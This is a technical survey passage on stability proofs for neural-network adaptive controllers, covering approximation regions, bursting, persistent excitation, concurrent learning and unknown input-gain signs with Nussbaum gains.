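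The condition is harder to meet for plants in which each state drives the next. In *Memory Augmented Neural Network Adaptive Controller for Strict Feedback Nonlinear Systems* (2019), the later networks receive the weights of the earlier ones as inputs, so the region must contain those weights too. The paper subtracts bounds on the reference and on the ideal weights from the region's radius. The remainder is available for the state and the weight errors, but there may be none if the ideal weights are large.

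### Why a larger region can make matters worse

Enlarging a region that is too small raises ε̄ unless the designer adds neurons, as Sun and Zou point out. The ideal weights can also grow, and in the numerical example they affect the limit on |e| far more than ε̄ does, because that limit is close to |W\*|/√γ.

Suppose the network with ideal weights of size 10 covers only −3 to 3. The limit of 3.2 lets the state reach 4.2, so the designer widens the region to ±4.2 and adds bumps at the same spacing. If f grows in proportion to x, so do the individual weights, and |W\*| grows roughly as the width to the power 1.5. This raises |W\*| to 16.6, and the state can now reach 6.2. Widening the region to ±6.3 lets the state reach 10.6, and for this f and these gains, no region is large enough.

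The designer can avoid this problem by keeping the region at ±4.2 and changing the gains. Raising the learning rate from 10 to 30 limits |e| to 3.0, which keeps the state inside the region. Choosing gains to suit the region in this way is what "semi-global" means in practice. However, the calculation requires |W\*|, and faster learning brings the problems with oscillations and unmodelled dynamics discussed earlier.

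Yu and Chen, in *Event-Triggered Neural-Network Adaptive Control for Strict-Feedback Nonlinear Systems*, call a region valid if a network approximates f on it and the state can remain there. To prove that valid regions exist, they use a property of the norm of the ideal weights in suitably designed networks. Replacing each bump with four identical copies, each with a quarter of the weight, halves this norm, |W\*|, without changing the sum. But the four copies all learn at once, so the network's output changes four times as fast, as if γ had been quadrupled.

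A small reconstruction error can also require many neurons. *Gaussian networks for direct adaptive control* (Sanner and Slotine, 1992) gives a procedure for choosing the network's size from the assumed smoothness of f. Their patent, *Stable adaptive neural network controller*, includes an example with two state variables. The bumps sit on a grid with a spacing of about 0.1, 31 along one axis and 71 along the other, for a total of 2,201 neurons. The estimated reconstruction error is below 0.001. This is a rare case in which the designer calculates ε̄, although the calculation depends on assumed limits on the size of f and how rapidly it varies.

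The number of points in a regular grid multiplies with every added dimension. A grid over the angles and velocities of a three-joint arm would need six dimensions, and one over the full motion of a rigid aircraft would need twelve.

| Grid | 2 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 12 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 and 71 points on alternate axes, as in the patent | 2,201 | 11 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 points on each axis | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
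| 3 points on each axis | 9 | 729 | 531,441 |

These counts apply to fixed bumps on a full grid. A multilayer network can move its bumps and may need far fewer, but (17) doesn't give a count for it. Fabri and Kadirkamanathan (1994), in *Dynamic Structure Neural Networks for Stable Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems*, add bumps only where the state goes, which saves neurons when the state stays in a small part of the region. A second controller takes over wherever there are no bumps.

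### A second controller outside the region

Sanner and Slotine introduced such a second controller because they expected the state to leave the region. Large errors early in learning or a sudden disturbance could push it out. If f changes sign just beyond the edge, the network's output there has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size and drives the plant in the wrong direction.

Their command comes from the network inside the normal operating range. Outside a slightly larger range, a sliding controller replaces the network and pushes the state back. In the thin layer between them, the command shifts gradually from the network to the sliding controller. Learning also fades out across this layer, so the network does not train on errors made where it can't represent f.

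The result is global, which few neural controllers can match, but the designer must know an upper bound on the size of f everywhere outside the normal range. In the simulation, this bound is 20, and the sliding controller's gain is just above it. During the first five seconds, the largest tracking error was a tenth of what the same controller produced without its network. Sanner and Slotine also warn that a sliding controller tuned for extreme accuracy may excite fast dynamics that the model leaves out.

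Panagi and Polycarpou relax the requirement of a known limit. Outside the region, the designer supplies only the shape of a bounding function, and the controller learns its scale. In their simulation, two coupled plants started well outside their regions and both returned. One started at 4.5, while its network covered −2 to 2. The actuators must still be strong enough to bring the state back.

### Learning the error bound, or keeping the state inside

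The learned scale comes from adaptive bounding, which Polycarpou (1996) used in *Stable adaptive neural control scheme for nonlinear systems* to avoid needing a known ε̄. The controller keeps an estimate of the bound, raises it while the tracking error is large, and applies a smooth control term of that size to oppose the error. A constant ε̄ must still exist for the estimate to approach, and in general it exists only on a compact set, so Polycarpou's guarantee is semi-global.

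Lv, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A DSC method for strict-feedback nonlinear systems*, combine adaptive bounding with an invariant set, a set that the state cannot leave once inside. They choose a level p and consider all states and weights with V no larger than p. On that set, every continuous function, including the plant's input gain, has a maximum and a minimum. They choose the controller's gains so that V′ is zero or negative wherever V equals p, so V can never cross that level.

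The logic is sound and avoids the circularity, but the required gains depend on those maxima and minima, which are unknown. For one setting that depends on such a minimum, Lv and colleagues recommend trial simulations. The starting value of V also depends on unknown ideal parameters, so a user can't check that it lies below p.

Their simulation of a motor-driven arm tracks its reference well with very small networks. One network has 11 bumps in a cube with sides of 20. In more than 60 per cent of that cube, no bump reaches 2 per cent of its peak height, however the bumps are arranged. Such a network can hardly approximate f throughout the cube, but it does not have to, because the controller never estimates f. The controller adapts two numbers for each stage of the plant and uses the bumps to strengthen the feedback where they are active. The good tracking is therefore evidence for the feedback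 design, but little evidence for the approximation on which the proof relies.

Barrier functions build the edge of the region into V. The designer can replace e²/2 with ½ log(b²/(b² − e²)), which goes to infinity as |e| approaches a chosen limit b. The error must start inside this limit, and it stays inside as long as V stays finite. The correction becomes very strong near the limit. With b = 1 and the other numbers as before, the update law multiplies the error by 1/(1 − e²), and the proof guarantees only that this factor stays below about 22,000. The actual factor would probably be far smaller, but a real actuator saturates long before it can deliver a correction of that size, and |e| is then no longer guaranteed to stay below b.

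### Feeding the network the reference

Sun and Zou avoid the question of where the state goes by giving the network the reference x_d as its input. The designer chooses the reference, so its region is known in advance and never grows. Measurement noise does not enter the network, and the designer can calculate the basis functions before the plant starts. In the one-variable case, equation (4) becomes

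(18) e′ = −k e + [f(x) − f(x_d)] + W̃ᵀφ(x_d) + ε(x_d)

The term in brackets is new, and the network does not compensate for it. If the slope of f never exceeds m, the term is at most m|e|, and feedback with k greater than m outweighs it. For a steeper function such as x³, the designer needs a known function that bounds the difference between f(x) and f(x_d), and the controller uses that bound to set the strength of its feedback. Sun and Zou later require only the shape of the bound to be known, and the controller learns its scale.

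The stated error bound repeats the shortcut described above, since it treats a falling Lyapunov function as a falling tracking error. This matters less here because the network's region no longer depends on that bound. A more serious problem arises when the plant's inertia-like factor g(x), which multiplies the acceleration, varies with the state. The Lyapunov function then contains an integral of g times the change in half the squared error. Sun and Zou use a lemma to show that this integral is positive, but the lemma applies only when g depends on the error alone. If the error grows from 0 to 1 while g is 1 and shrinks back to 0 while g is 2, the integral is ½ − 1 = −½, and a Lyapunov function can't be negative. The argument holds for constant g. The paper has no simulation.

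In the runaway example, this controller would keep the plant from escaping. At x = 2.5, the bounding term supplies close to 15.6, the value of f, in addition to the ordinary feedback. But the reference in that example is constant at zero, where f is also zero, so the network has nothing to learn, and the added protection comes entirely from the designer's prior knowledge of how steeply f can grow.

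## Sudden oscillations in adaptive controllers and the need for persistent excitation

The proofs described so far allow the weights to settle anywhere, as long as the tracking error stays small. Engineers found this freedom to be dangerous in simpler adaptive controllers that estimated only a few numbers. Some of these ran well for days, suddenly began to oscillate widely, and then calmed down without intervention. This behaviour is known as bursting. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) counts it among the failures that justify practitioners' distrust of adaptive control. His 1985 paper, *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several widely used estimation algorithms can burst when their signals carry too little information.

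### A plant held at a constant set point

Anderson's example is a plant with one variable and two unknown numbers:

(19) y′ + c y = b u

The true values are b = c = 1, but the controller has only the estimates b̂ and ĉ. The designer wants the output y to approach a set point r at a rate of 5 per second. Engineers describe this as a closed-loop pole at −5: deviations shrink like exp(−5t), whereas with a pole at +5 they would grow like exp(5t). The command is

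(20) u = (5(r − y) + ĉ y)/b̂

and with correct estimates it gives y′ = 5(r − y), as intended.

Once the plant has settled at a constant set point, y′ is zero and (19) reduces to c y = b u. The measurements then determine only the ratio b/c. Every pair of estimates with b̂ = ĉ fits them, so the estimates can drift along that line. An estimator's corrections point across the line, but measurement noise tilts each one slightly, which also moves the estimates a little along it. Over a long time, these small movements can add up. If both estimates have reached some value s, then (19) and (20) give y′ = (5/s)(r − y), so the actual closed-loop pole is at −5/s.

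| Both estimates | Feedback gain on y | Pole the designer expects | Real pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 49 | −5 | −50 |
| −0.5 | −11 | −5 | +10 |

In the last row, the estimates fit the data as well as the true values do, yet the loop is unstable. A deviation of 0.001 from the set point grows to 1 in about 0.7 seconds. This growth also ends the burst, because it makes the prediction error large. With estimates of −0.5, the model predicts that the output will return to the set point at a rate of 5 per second, but the output is moving away at 10 per second. The error drives the estimates back towards the true values, and the loop settles. The signals then become small again, and the estimates resume wandering. A real plant might start to oscillate well before the estimates change sign, because a gain of 49 is likely to excite unmodelled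 dynamics.

A leak like the one in (5) does not fix this. The data do not constrain the estimates along the line, so a leak would slowly pull both to zero, which is a problem because (20) divides by b̂. Projection could keep b̂ away from zero if the designer knew the sign of b and a lower bound on its size. Another estimation algorithm is also unlikely to help. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) constructs a burst for a wide class of estimators and derives a lower bound on their worst-case error when excitation is insufficient and small perturbations are present.

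The neural controller of lines (1) to (5) avoids this failure because its designer knows the input gain. If b were known in Anderson's example, the equation c y = b u would determine c. But a constant set point still determines only one combination of the network's weights, the network's output at that point. If the network has 20 bumps, its weights could be wrong in 19 other directions without affecting the plant until the reference moves.

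### What persistent excitation requires

Let φ(t) list the signals that multiply the unknowns. For (19) these are −y and u, and for a network with fixed bumps they are the heights of the bumps at the current state. The list is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number μ above zero such that

(21) ∫ (vᵀφ(τ))² dτ ≥ μ, integrated from t to t + T, for every time t and every v of length 1

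Here v is a possible error in the estimates, and vᵀφ is its effect on the model's prediction. The condition therefore requires every possible error to affect the prediction in every window.

A constant φ cannot satisfy (21) when there are two or more unknowns. In Anderson's example, with y = u = 1, φ is (−1, 1), so the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 gives vᵀφ = 0 at all times. The estimates wander along a line in this direction. If the output instead follows sin t, then u must be sin t + cos t, and (21) holds with T = 2π and μ = 1.2. Along v, an oscillation ten times slower gives a hundredth of the excitation per second, and one with 5 per cent of the amplitude gives a four-hundredth.

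*Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (Patil, 2026) describes persistent excitation geometrically. The accumulated squared prediction error forms a surface over all possible estimates. One measurement curves this surface in a single direction, producing a valley with a flat floor. Under persistent excitation, the valleys from different moments in each window combine into a bowl with one lowest point. A leak also turns the valley into a bowl, but the designer chooses where the bowl slopes, and the data provide no more information for telling estimates apart. Projection only limits how far the estimate can move along the valley floor.

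### Counting frequencies

Inequality (21) applies to signals inside the feedback loop, which the designer does not choose directly. For linear plants, the designer can replace it with a condition on the reference. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* (Boyd and Sastry, 1986) shows that the estimates converge to their correct values if the reference contains enough frequencies, and otherwise only to a subspace that is easy to describe. According to *On parameter convergence in adaptive control*, a reference with as many spectral lines as there are unknown parameters is enough. A constant counts as one line and a sinusoid as two, so sin t suffices for the two unknowns in (19) and a constant does not.

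The rule of one sinusoid for every two parameters does not strictly apply to neural networks. Bumps distort the signal that passes through them, so a single sinusoid in the reference can excite a whole row of bumps if it sweeps the state back and forth across them. The rule still gives an idea of how much independent variation the weights need. For a thousand weights, it would require 500 sinusoids. If they all had to lie below 1 hertz, they would be about 0.002 hertz apart, and distinguishing neighbours would take a window of roughly eight minutes.

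### What the condition buys, and at what price

With persistent excitation and no reconstruction error, the weight error goes to zero exponentially along with the tracking error. The whole system is then asymptotically stable, which the proof for the one-variable plant could not establish. Small disturbances leave only small weight errors, even without a leak. Patil, Griffis and colleagues (2023) prove a corresponding result for deep networks in *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control*, where excitation adds a positive term to the rate of convergence and shrinks the region the errors settle in. Without excitation, their leak still keeps everything bounded. They use the learned model to predict the plant's behaviour when sensor data is interrupted. A controller with merely bounded weights could not be relied on for this. In simulations of a robot arm and an underwater vehicle,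 their method worked considerably better than the baselines.

Convergence may be very slow. For the one-variable network controller, slowly changing weights produce a tracking error of about W̃ᵀφ/k, so the weight error in direction v shrinks at a rate of γ/k times the average of (vᵀφ)². With k = 5, γ = 10, and an average of 0.001 in the least excited direction, that rate is 0.002 per second, and the error in that direction would take more than eight minutes to fall by two-thirds. Such weakly excited directions are common when bumps overlap, because neighbouring bumps rise and fall almost together, which makes their individual weights hard to determine from the data.

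Excitation also conflicts with the purpose of most controllers, because the better a controller holds a plant still, the less it can learn about it. In *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, Li and van Kampen (2025) try to stop a learning flight controller from sending oscillating commands to the actuators. They still assume persistent excitation, and in simulation they supply it through a varying reference and noise added to the control input. They warn that engineers must assess the assumptions carefully before using the method in practice. The added noise would affect passengers and actuators for as long as the controller needed to keep learning.

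The designer usually cannot verify persistent excitation in advance, because it must hold over every future time window, and in a nonlinear loop the signals depend on the state, which depends on the weights being learned. Huang's *On Parameter Convergence of Adaptive Fully Linearizable Systems* offers a solution for plants with a finite set of unknown parameters. If a proof already guarantees that the tracking error vanishes and the parameter estimates stop changing, the signals must approach those of the reference, which the designer can check for excitation beforehand under some further assumptions. A network with a reconstruction error generally has no such guarantee, since its tracking error is only ultimately bounded.

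### Bumps are excited only along the path

The condition has a more practical version for a network of bumps on a regular grid. *Composite learning adaptive backstepping control using neural networks with compact supports* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the known result that if the state keeps returning to the same path, the bumps near that path are almost always persistently exciting. The weights of those bumps can then converge, and the network learns f along the path. The remaining weights receive almost no information.

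Suppose Sanner and Slotine's grid of 2,201 bumps is centred on zero and the reference is sin t, so that position and velocity trace a circle of radius 1. Only about 250 bumps are centred within 0.2 of the circle. The other 1,950 or so do not matter as long as the plant repeats this motion. A gust or a new task can take the plant to states where the network has learned nothing, even if tracking has been excellent until then.

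Pan and colleagues consider even a repeating path too strict a requirement in practice. An industrial arm doing the same job all day would meet it, but an aircraft flying from one place to another would not.

### Deep networks and weight symmetries

The inner weights of a deep network do not simply multiply known signals, so the proofs replace φ with the Jacobian. The Jacobian lists how much a small change in each weight would change the network's output at the current state and weights. Makumi, Patil and Dixon (2025), in *Lyapunov-based adaptive deep system identification for approximate dynamic programming*, assume (21) in this form and prove that the weights of all layers converge to a neighbourhood of the ideal ones. In their simulation, the network approximated the plant with about half the error of a baseline that updates its inner layers only in batches.

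With some networks, however, no motion of the plant can satisfy the condition. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (Hart, Patil et al., 2025) gives the example of a network with two weights and output w₁w₀x. Doubling w₁ and halving w₀ leaves the output unchanged. The Jacobian is (w₀x, w₁x), and its product with the direction (w₁, −w₀) is zero for every x. Once the weights have settled, the integral in (21) is therefore zero in that direction whatever the plant does. Patil distinguishes such continuous symmetries from discrete ones, such as exchanging two hidden neurons, which produce separate but equivalent sets of weights and need not make the Jacobian condition fail.

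Discrete symmetries can still limit the network if the neurons start identical. When every weight in the 1996 robot-arm controller starts at zero and the learning rates are equal within each layer, (12) and (13) change all the hidden neurons in the same way. The neurons therefore stay identical, and ten can do no more than one. Slightly different starting weights would avoid this.

To make the ideal weights unique, Hart and colleagues and Patil and colleagues define them as the minimum of a loss that includes a penalty on large weights. They need this loss to be strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, over a search region that contains the all-zero weights. The two-weight network shows how much this can cost. Let the true function be px, with p positive, and scale x so that x² averages 1. The loss is

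(p − w₁w₀)² + ρ(w₁² + w₀²)

where ρ is the strength of the penalty. Near zero, this surface curves downwards along w₁ = w₀ unless ρ is at least p. But if ρ is that large, the minimum lies at w₁ = w₀ = 0, and the "ideal" network outputs zero everywhere. Both papers warn that a strong penalty harms the approximation, and here no useful compromise exists. A smaller search region around a good solution would avoid the problem, but the designer would have to know roughly where the solution was.

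Hart and colleagues also offer a simpler test, which requires the Jacobians at enough different inputs, taken together, to have full rank for all weights in the region. Every network with a hidden layer fails this test when all its weights are zero, because the inner weights have no effect while the outer ones are zero. A local version of the test has to hold only at the ideal weights, but these are unknown.

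### Learning from stored data

Concurrent learning, for which Patil cites two papers by Chowdhary and Johnson from 2010 and 2011, replaces continual excitation with memory. The controller records a number of past states xᵢ, along with the value fᵢ of the unknown function at each, and keeps learning from them while it runs. With φᵢ for φ(xᵢ), the update law (5) becomes

(22) Ŵ′ = γ(φ(x) e + Σ φᵢ(fᵢ − φᵢᵀŴ))

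The sum adds the term −W̃ᵀGW̃ to V′, where G = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ. If the stored points are varied enough for G to have full rank, this term is negative for every nonzero weight error, even after the plant has settled. In Anderson's example, two records are enough. At the set point, y = u = 1 and y′ = 0, which gives b = c. At the start of a run from y = 0 towards r = 1, a controller with correct estimates applies u = 5 and measures y′ = 5, which gives b = 1. Together, the two records determine both b and c, so the estimates can no longer drift along the line b = c.

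The main practical advantage is that the controller can check this condition while it runs, by computing the smallest eigenvalue of G. But that eigenvalue must be well above zero to give a small limit on the tracking error. For the one-variable controller with k = 5, γ = 10, ε̄ = 0.1, no leak, 20 bumps and 20 stored points, the limit no longer contains |W\*|, which dominated the earlier bound. In the best case, each stored point fully excites a different bump and no other, so all the eigenvalues are 1 and the limit is 0.2, compared with 3.2 for the version with the leak. If the bumps overlap so much that the eigenvalues range from 0.01 to 4, the data still pass the rank test, but the limit rises to 28.

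Other assumptions concern the records. The controller uses the plant's equation to compute fᵢ as x′ − u, so it needs the rate of change of the state, which is noisy or impossible to measure. Patil notes that an integral version avoids measuring it. The records also have to describe the present plant. If a wing is damaged, the controller keeps learning from data about the undamaged aircraft until it replaces those records.

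Hart and colleagues extend the method to all layers of a deep network, where the matrix contains Jacobians and so changes with the weights. Their theorem assumes that the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number after some time T. Although the data come from a finite period, the condition again covers the whole future, and data that satisfy it now might not satisfy it after further learning. The bound on the final errors also depends on the starting state, because that state affects which data the controller collects.

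In Hart and colleagues' simulations, the network approximated the plant 40.5 to 73.6 per cent better than the baseline did, but the tracking error stayed about the same. Comparing tracking error alone would not have revealed the improvement.

### One informative window

Pan and colleagues require (21) to hold for only one window, a condition known as interval excitation. Their method, composite learning, integrates φφᵀ over a moving window, using filtered signals so that it needs no derivatives of the state. When the smallest singular value of the resulting matrix is large enough, the controller stores the matrix and keeps learning from it. The bumps are exactly zero beyond a certain distance from their centres, so the controller can identify which ones the path has activated and leave the rest out of the calculation. In one illustration, at most 27 of 343 bumps are active at any moment.

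If the informative window occurs, the tracking error and the weight errors of the activated bumps shrink exponentially to small values, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will occur. A constant set point does not provide one, because it activates two or three overlapping bumps and the data determine only one combination of their weights. This is a counterexample to Pan and colleagues' claim that any path with a continuous velocity will eventually provide interval excitation for the bumps it activates. The proof also requires an input gain of exactly 1, a known limit on the reconstruction error, ideal weights inside a known ball and sufficiently large feedback gains. As with concurrent learning, the plant must not change after the controller has stored its data.

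### Evidence from hardware

Pan et al., Hart et al., Patil et al., and Makumi et al. all tested their methods in simulation. Chowdhary and Johnson flight-tested a concurrent-learning controller in 2011, and Pan et al. cite a composite-learning controller that ran on an industrial robot arm. Good tracking in such trials is not evidence of excitation, because tracking does not depend on excitation. A log of the smallest eigenvalue during operation would be direct evidence, and a controller with stored data can compute that eigenvalue as it runs.

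Some designers avoid making safety depend on excitation. In *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems*, Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) add a second controller that overrides the learning one whenever its command could take the plant out of a safe region, which avoids "a priori unverifiable conditions" in the safety guarantee. In their two simulations, the controllers without this addition failed to keep the plant safe. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the network learns the optimal command, but the designer has to know the input gain and a bound on how strongly the unknown dynamics can push the plant towards the edge of the region.

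## Controllers that must know the sign and size of the input gain

Ogri and colleagues are not alone in assuming a known input gain. Lines (1) to (8) set it to exactly 1. A more general one-variable plant is

(23) x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

where the input gain g(x) may be unknown and may vary with the state. Its size determines how strongly a command moves the plant, and its sign determines the direction.

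### What a wrong sign does

If g is −1 but the designer believes it is +1, the term −k e in (4) becomes +k e, and feedback amplifies the error. Learning makes this worse because, with the reference at zero, a positive x raises the active weights, and larger weights push x further up. With k = 5, γ = 10, f = 0, no leak and a single bump of height 1, a deviation grows at a rate of 6.5 per second, compared with 5 for the feedback alone. It takes about 1.1 seconds to grow from 0.001 to 1. A leak of σ = 0.1 only lowers the rate to 6.4.

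The Lyapunov proof breaks down too, because the two terms that cancelled in the step to (7) now add up.

A mistake about size does less harm. If g is 0.1 instead of 1, feedback is ten times weaker than intended and the network has to learn f/g, which is ten times larger than f, but both still act in the right direction. The usual assumption covers size and sign together:

(24) 0 < g_min ≤ |g(x)| ≤ g_max, and the designer knows the sign of g

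A continuous g that satisfies (24) can never change sign, because it would have to pass through zero. The assumption remains common. Sun and Zou's 2025 controller requires no knowledge of where the state goes, but it still requires a gain that has a known sign and never crosses zero.

### Dividing by an estimated gain

If the designer knew f and g, the command u = (v − f(x))/g(x) would give x′ = v for any desired rate v. An obvious adaptive version uses estimates of both:

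(25) u = (v − f̂(x))/ĝ(x)

The control law u = (v − f̂)/ĝ fails when ĝ comes close to zero. With v = 1 and f̂ = 0, an estimate of ĝ = 0.1 produces a command of 10, and an estimate of 0.01 produces 100. At −0.01 the command is −100, so a tiny change in the estimate reverses a very large command. If the first estimate has the wrong sign, such as −0.5 when the true gain is 1, a continuously changing estimate must pass through zero to reach the true value.

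One remedy is to correct the gain estimate before dividing by it. Lozano and Brogliato (1992), in *Adaptive Control of a Simple Nonlinear System without a priori Information*, use a least-squares estimator, which also keeps a matrix describing how uncertain its estimates are. They show that the estimated gain and its row of this matrix are never both zero. Whenever the estimate becomes too small, the controller adds a correction built from that row. The tracking error then goes to zero even if the sign of the gain is unknown. But how far the corrected estimate stays from zero depends on the true gain and the initial estimation errors, so the designer can't calculate the largest command beforehand. The proof also requires a constant gain and an f made of known functions with unknown coefficients, so it doesn't allow for a reconstruction error.

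Neural controllers often avoid dividing by an estimated gain. In *Practical Adaptive Neural Control of Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Time Delays*, Hong, Ge and Lee use the network to estimate f/g as a single function. Their Lyapunov function V contains e²/(2g) in place of e²/2. This adds the term −g′e²/(2g²) to V′, where g′ is the rate at which the gain changes as the plant moves, and the feedback must be strong enough to outweigh this term.

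One of the feedback gains in Hong and colleagues' controller must exceed a threshold that depends on g_min and the fastest rate of change of g. They say the designer need not know g_min or g_max, because these bounds are used only in the analysis. But without knowing g_min, the designer can choose a large feedback gain and still can't confirm that it exceeds the threshold. They also assume that g does not depend on the state variable that the command acts on directly, so in a plant with one state variable, g must be constant. Where g is small, f/g is large, so the ideal weights that dominated the earlier error bounds are also large.

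Lv and colleagues object to (24) itself, because the bounds may be difficult or impossible to know in advance and may not exist. Their example is g = eˣ, which is positive everywhere but approaches zero as x decreases and grows without limit as x increases. On the interval from −3 to 3 it has bounds of about 0.05 and 20, and their invariant-set proof relies on bounds of this kind. They still need to know the sign of g. The example also shows that a plant can be controllable in theory but hardly so in practice, since at x = −10, moving it at one unit per second takes a command of about 22,000.

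### A sign hidden in another assumption

Some papers don't mention the sign of the input gain. In *Several Extensions in Methods for Adaptive Output Feedback Control*, Kim, Calise and Hovakimyan found an assumption about the sign inside a condition that earlier papers, including their own, had stated in different terms. Suppose the plant is x′ = bu and the designer's model is x′ = b̂u. The controller sends u = (v − a)/b̂, where a is the network's output, which should equal the modelling error bu − b̂u. Substituting for u gives a modelling error of (b/b̂ − 1)(v − a), so what the network has to learn depends on its own output.

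The earlier papers assumed that this relation is a contraction, meaning that changing a must change the modelling error by a smaller amount. The network's output and the modelling error can then agree at exactly one value. In the example, the condition is |1 − b/b̂| < 1, which holds only if b/b̂ lies between 0 and 2. The designer's model gain b̂ must therefore have the same sign as the true gain b and be more than half its size. This requirement is easy to miss because the contraction condition can look like a technicality about solving an equation.

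Kim and colleagues replace it with an argument based on the mean value theorem, and the sign appears explicitly in their update law. This removes the condition on size, but the proof still requires limits on how the gain varies. Their simulation does not test the change, because the plant and the designer's model both have an input gain of exactly 1.

With several inputs, g becomes a matrix. Matsuno and Cheah (2025) point out in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian* that two earlier controllers with deep networks either require this matrix to be known or simplify it to the identity, so that each command affects one state variable with a gain of 1. Their controller, which they ran on an industrial robot, learns the matrix that maps joint velocities to the velocity of the robot's hand, then multiplies the desired hand velocity by the pseudoinverse of that learned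 matrix. This is the matrix version of dividing by an estimate, and the pseudoinverse becomes very large when the learned matrix is nearly singular.

### Must the controller know the sign?

In 1983 the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every plant x′ = ax + bu with a and b unknown and b not zero. Nussbaum, in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983), disproved this the same year. The controller tries both directions in turn, with increasing strength, until one of them works. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, give a simple version that uses the gain k² cos k, where k is a number that rises as long as x is not zero. For an unstable plant with b = +1 or −1, the equations are

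(26) x′ = x + bu, u = k² cos(k) x, k′ = x², with x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0

Multiplying the first equation by x gives x x′ = x²(1 + b k² cos k). Since x² is k′, the right-hand side is k′(1 + b k² cos k), and both sides can be integrated exactly:

(27) x²/2 = 1/2 + k + b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k)

The left side can't be negative. On the right, b k² sin k alternates between positive and negative values, and its swings eventually outgrow 1/2 + k, so the right side reaches zero at some finite k whichever sign b has. The controller's k can approach that value but never pass it. Both k and x therefore stay bounded, and x goes to zero.

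| | b = +1 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest x | 2.3, after 0.7 seconds | 7.1, after 1.1 seconds |
| k when x is largest | 1.86 | 4.76 |
| Final value of k | 2.80 | 6.13 |
| Largest command | 8.8 | 141 |

With b = −1, the controller first pushes in the right direction, but k² cos k reaches only 0.55 and must exceed 1 to stop x from growing. From k = 1.57 to k = 4.71, the controller pushes the wrong way and makes x grow faster. Past k = 4.71, the direction is right again and the push becomes strong enough to stop the growth. If the sign were known, the controller could use u = 2x, and x would fall steadily from 1 to zero with a command that never exceeds 2.

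A weaker input gain can change the number of reversals as well as the size of the peak. With b = −0.1, x rises to 3.9 and begins to fall, but the next reversal comes before x reaches zero, and x climbs to 6.8 before the controller stabilizes it. A designer who doesn't know b can't predict how many reversals the plant will go through. Lozano and Brogliato call the transients of such schemes "quite violent" and consider them the schemes' main drawback.

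### Disturbances and the missing bound for all time

Equation (27) holds for a plant without disturbances. If a disturbance keeps x from settling, k′ = x² keeps k rising, like the estimate in the earlier example of parameter drift. Here the drift eventually reverses the controller's direction. After the run with b = −1, k is 6.13, and the controller no longer stabilizes the plant once k reaches about 7.84. If x fluctuates with a root mean square of 0.01, k rises by 0.0001 per second and reaches that value in less than five hours. A burst in x then quickly raises k to the next range where the controller acts in the right direction, and the plant settles again.

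Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) describe this behaviour for a family of sign-searching controllers in which k′ is a power of x. With even powers, arbitrarily small sinusoidal disturbances cause bursting. Bursting does not occur with k′ = x, because positive and negative deviations offset each other. In their simulations of this case, a disturbance of 1000 cos 10t had only a marginal effect. But their theorem for k′ = x requires the integral of the disturbance to stay bounded. A sinusoid meets this condition, but a network's reconstruction error at a fixed set point does not, because it is a constant offset.

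Berger and colleagues describe another remedy, which stops k from rising while |x| is below a chosen limit λ. For a linear plant with one variable, k then converges and x approaches the interval from −λ to λ under any bounded disturbance, whatever the sign of b. Unlike the dead-zone for neural controllers described earlier, this one lets the designer choose λ without knowing the size of the disturbance. However, k may go through more reversals before it settles if λ is smaller.

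In a neural controller the weights change as well, and the proof starts from an inequality for V instead of an exact solution. Psillakis (2010), in *Further Results on the Use of Nussbaum Gains*, examined earlier proofs of this kind, which show forward completeness, meaning that no signal becomes infinite at a finite time. Much as in the argument for (27), if k became infinite before some time T, the swings of the gain would force a non-negative quantity to become negative. So for every T there is a bound that holds up to T. But stability requires a single bound that holds for all time, and the bounds might grow without limit as T increases.

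An example from Berger and colleagues shows the difference between a gain that is finite at every time and one that is bounded, although its controller knows the sign of the input gain. The plant is x′ = u + d, with u = −kx and k′ = x². For one disturbance d that approaches 3, the exact solution is x = (1 + t)^(−1/3) and k = 3(1 + t)^(1/3) − 3. Here x goes to zero and k is finite at every time, but k grows without bound.

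Psillakis constructed an example showing that the existing tools cannot, in general, prove boundedness for all time, although controllers built on them may still be stable. To close this gap in the proofs, he changed the update laws by adding a dead-zone with hysteresis and resetting. Hysteresis means learning stops when the error falls below one threshold and resumes only when it exceeds a higher one. With this change, the error enters an arbitrarily small region around zero in finite time, and all signals stay bounded for all time.

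Input gains that vary over time cause a further difficulty. *Asymptotic Tracking Control of Uncertain MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (2022) criticises several earlier results for such gains as valid only on finite time intervals. With k² cos k, the stretches in one direction add up to about as much as those in the other. If the input gain happens to be large whenever the controller pushes the wrong way and small whenever it pushes the right way, the wrong pushes could outweigh the right ones.

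*Adaptive Control with Global Exponential Stability for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (2022) instead uses "enhanced" functions, whose total push in either direction must repeatedly exceed the total in the other by a ratio that grows without limit. The function exp(k²) cos k has this property because each stretch contributes far more than all the earlier ones combined. If V′ ≤ (b(t)N(k) + 1)k′ for such an N, then V and k stay bounded for all time. This inequality has no constant like the c in (8), so a neural controller must first deal with the reconstruction error in some other way. The gain must also grow far faster than k².

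### An actuator at its limit

Even with b = −1, the search in (26) succeeded only because the actuator could deliver a command of 141. Once an actuator reaches its limit, a larger command has no further effect on the plant, so the effective input gain is zero and g_min in (24) does not exist.

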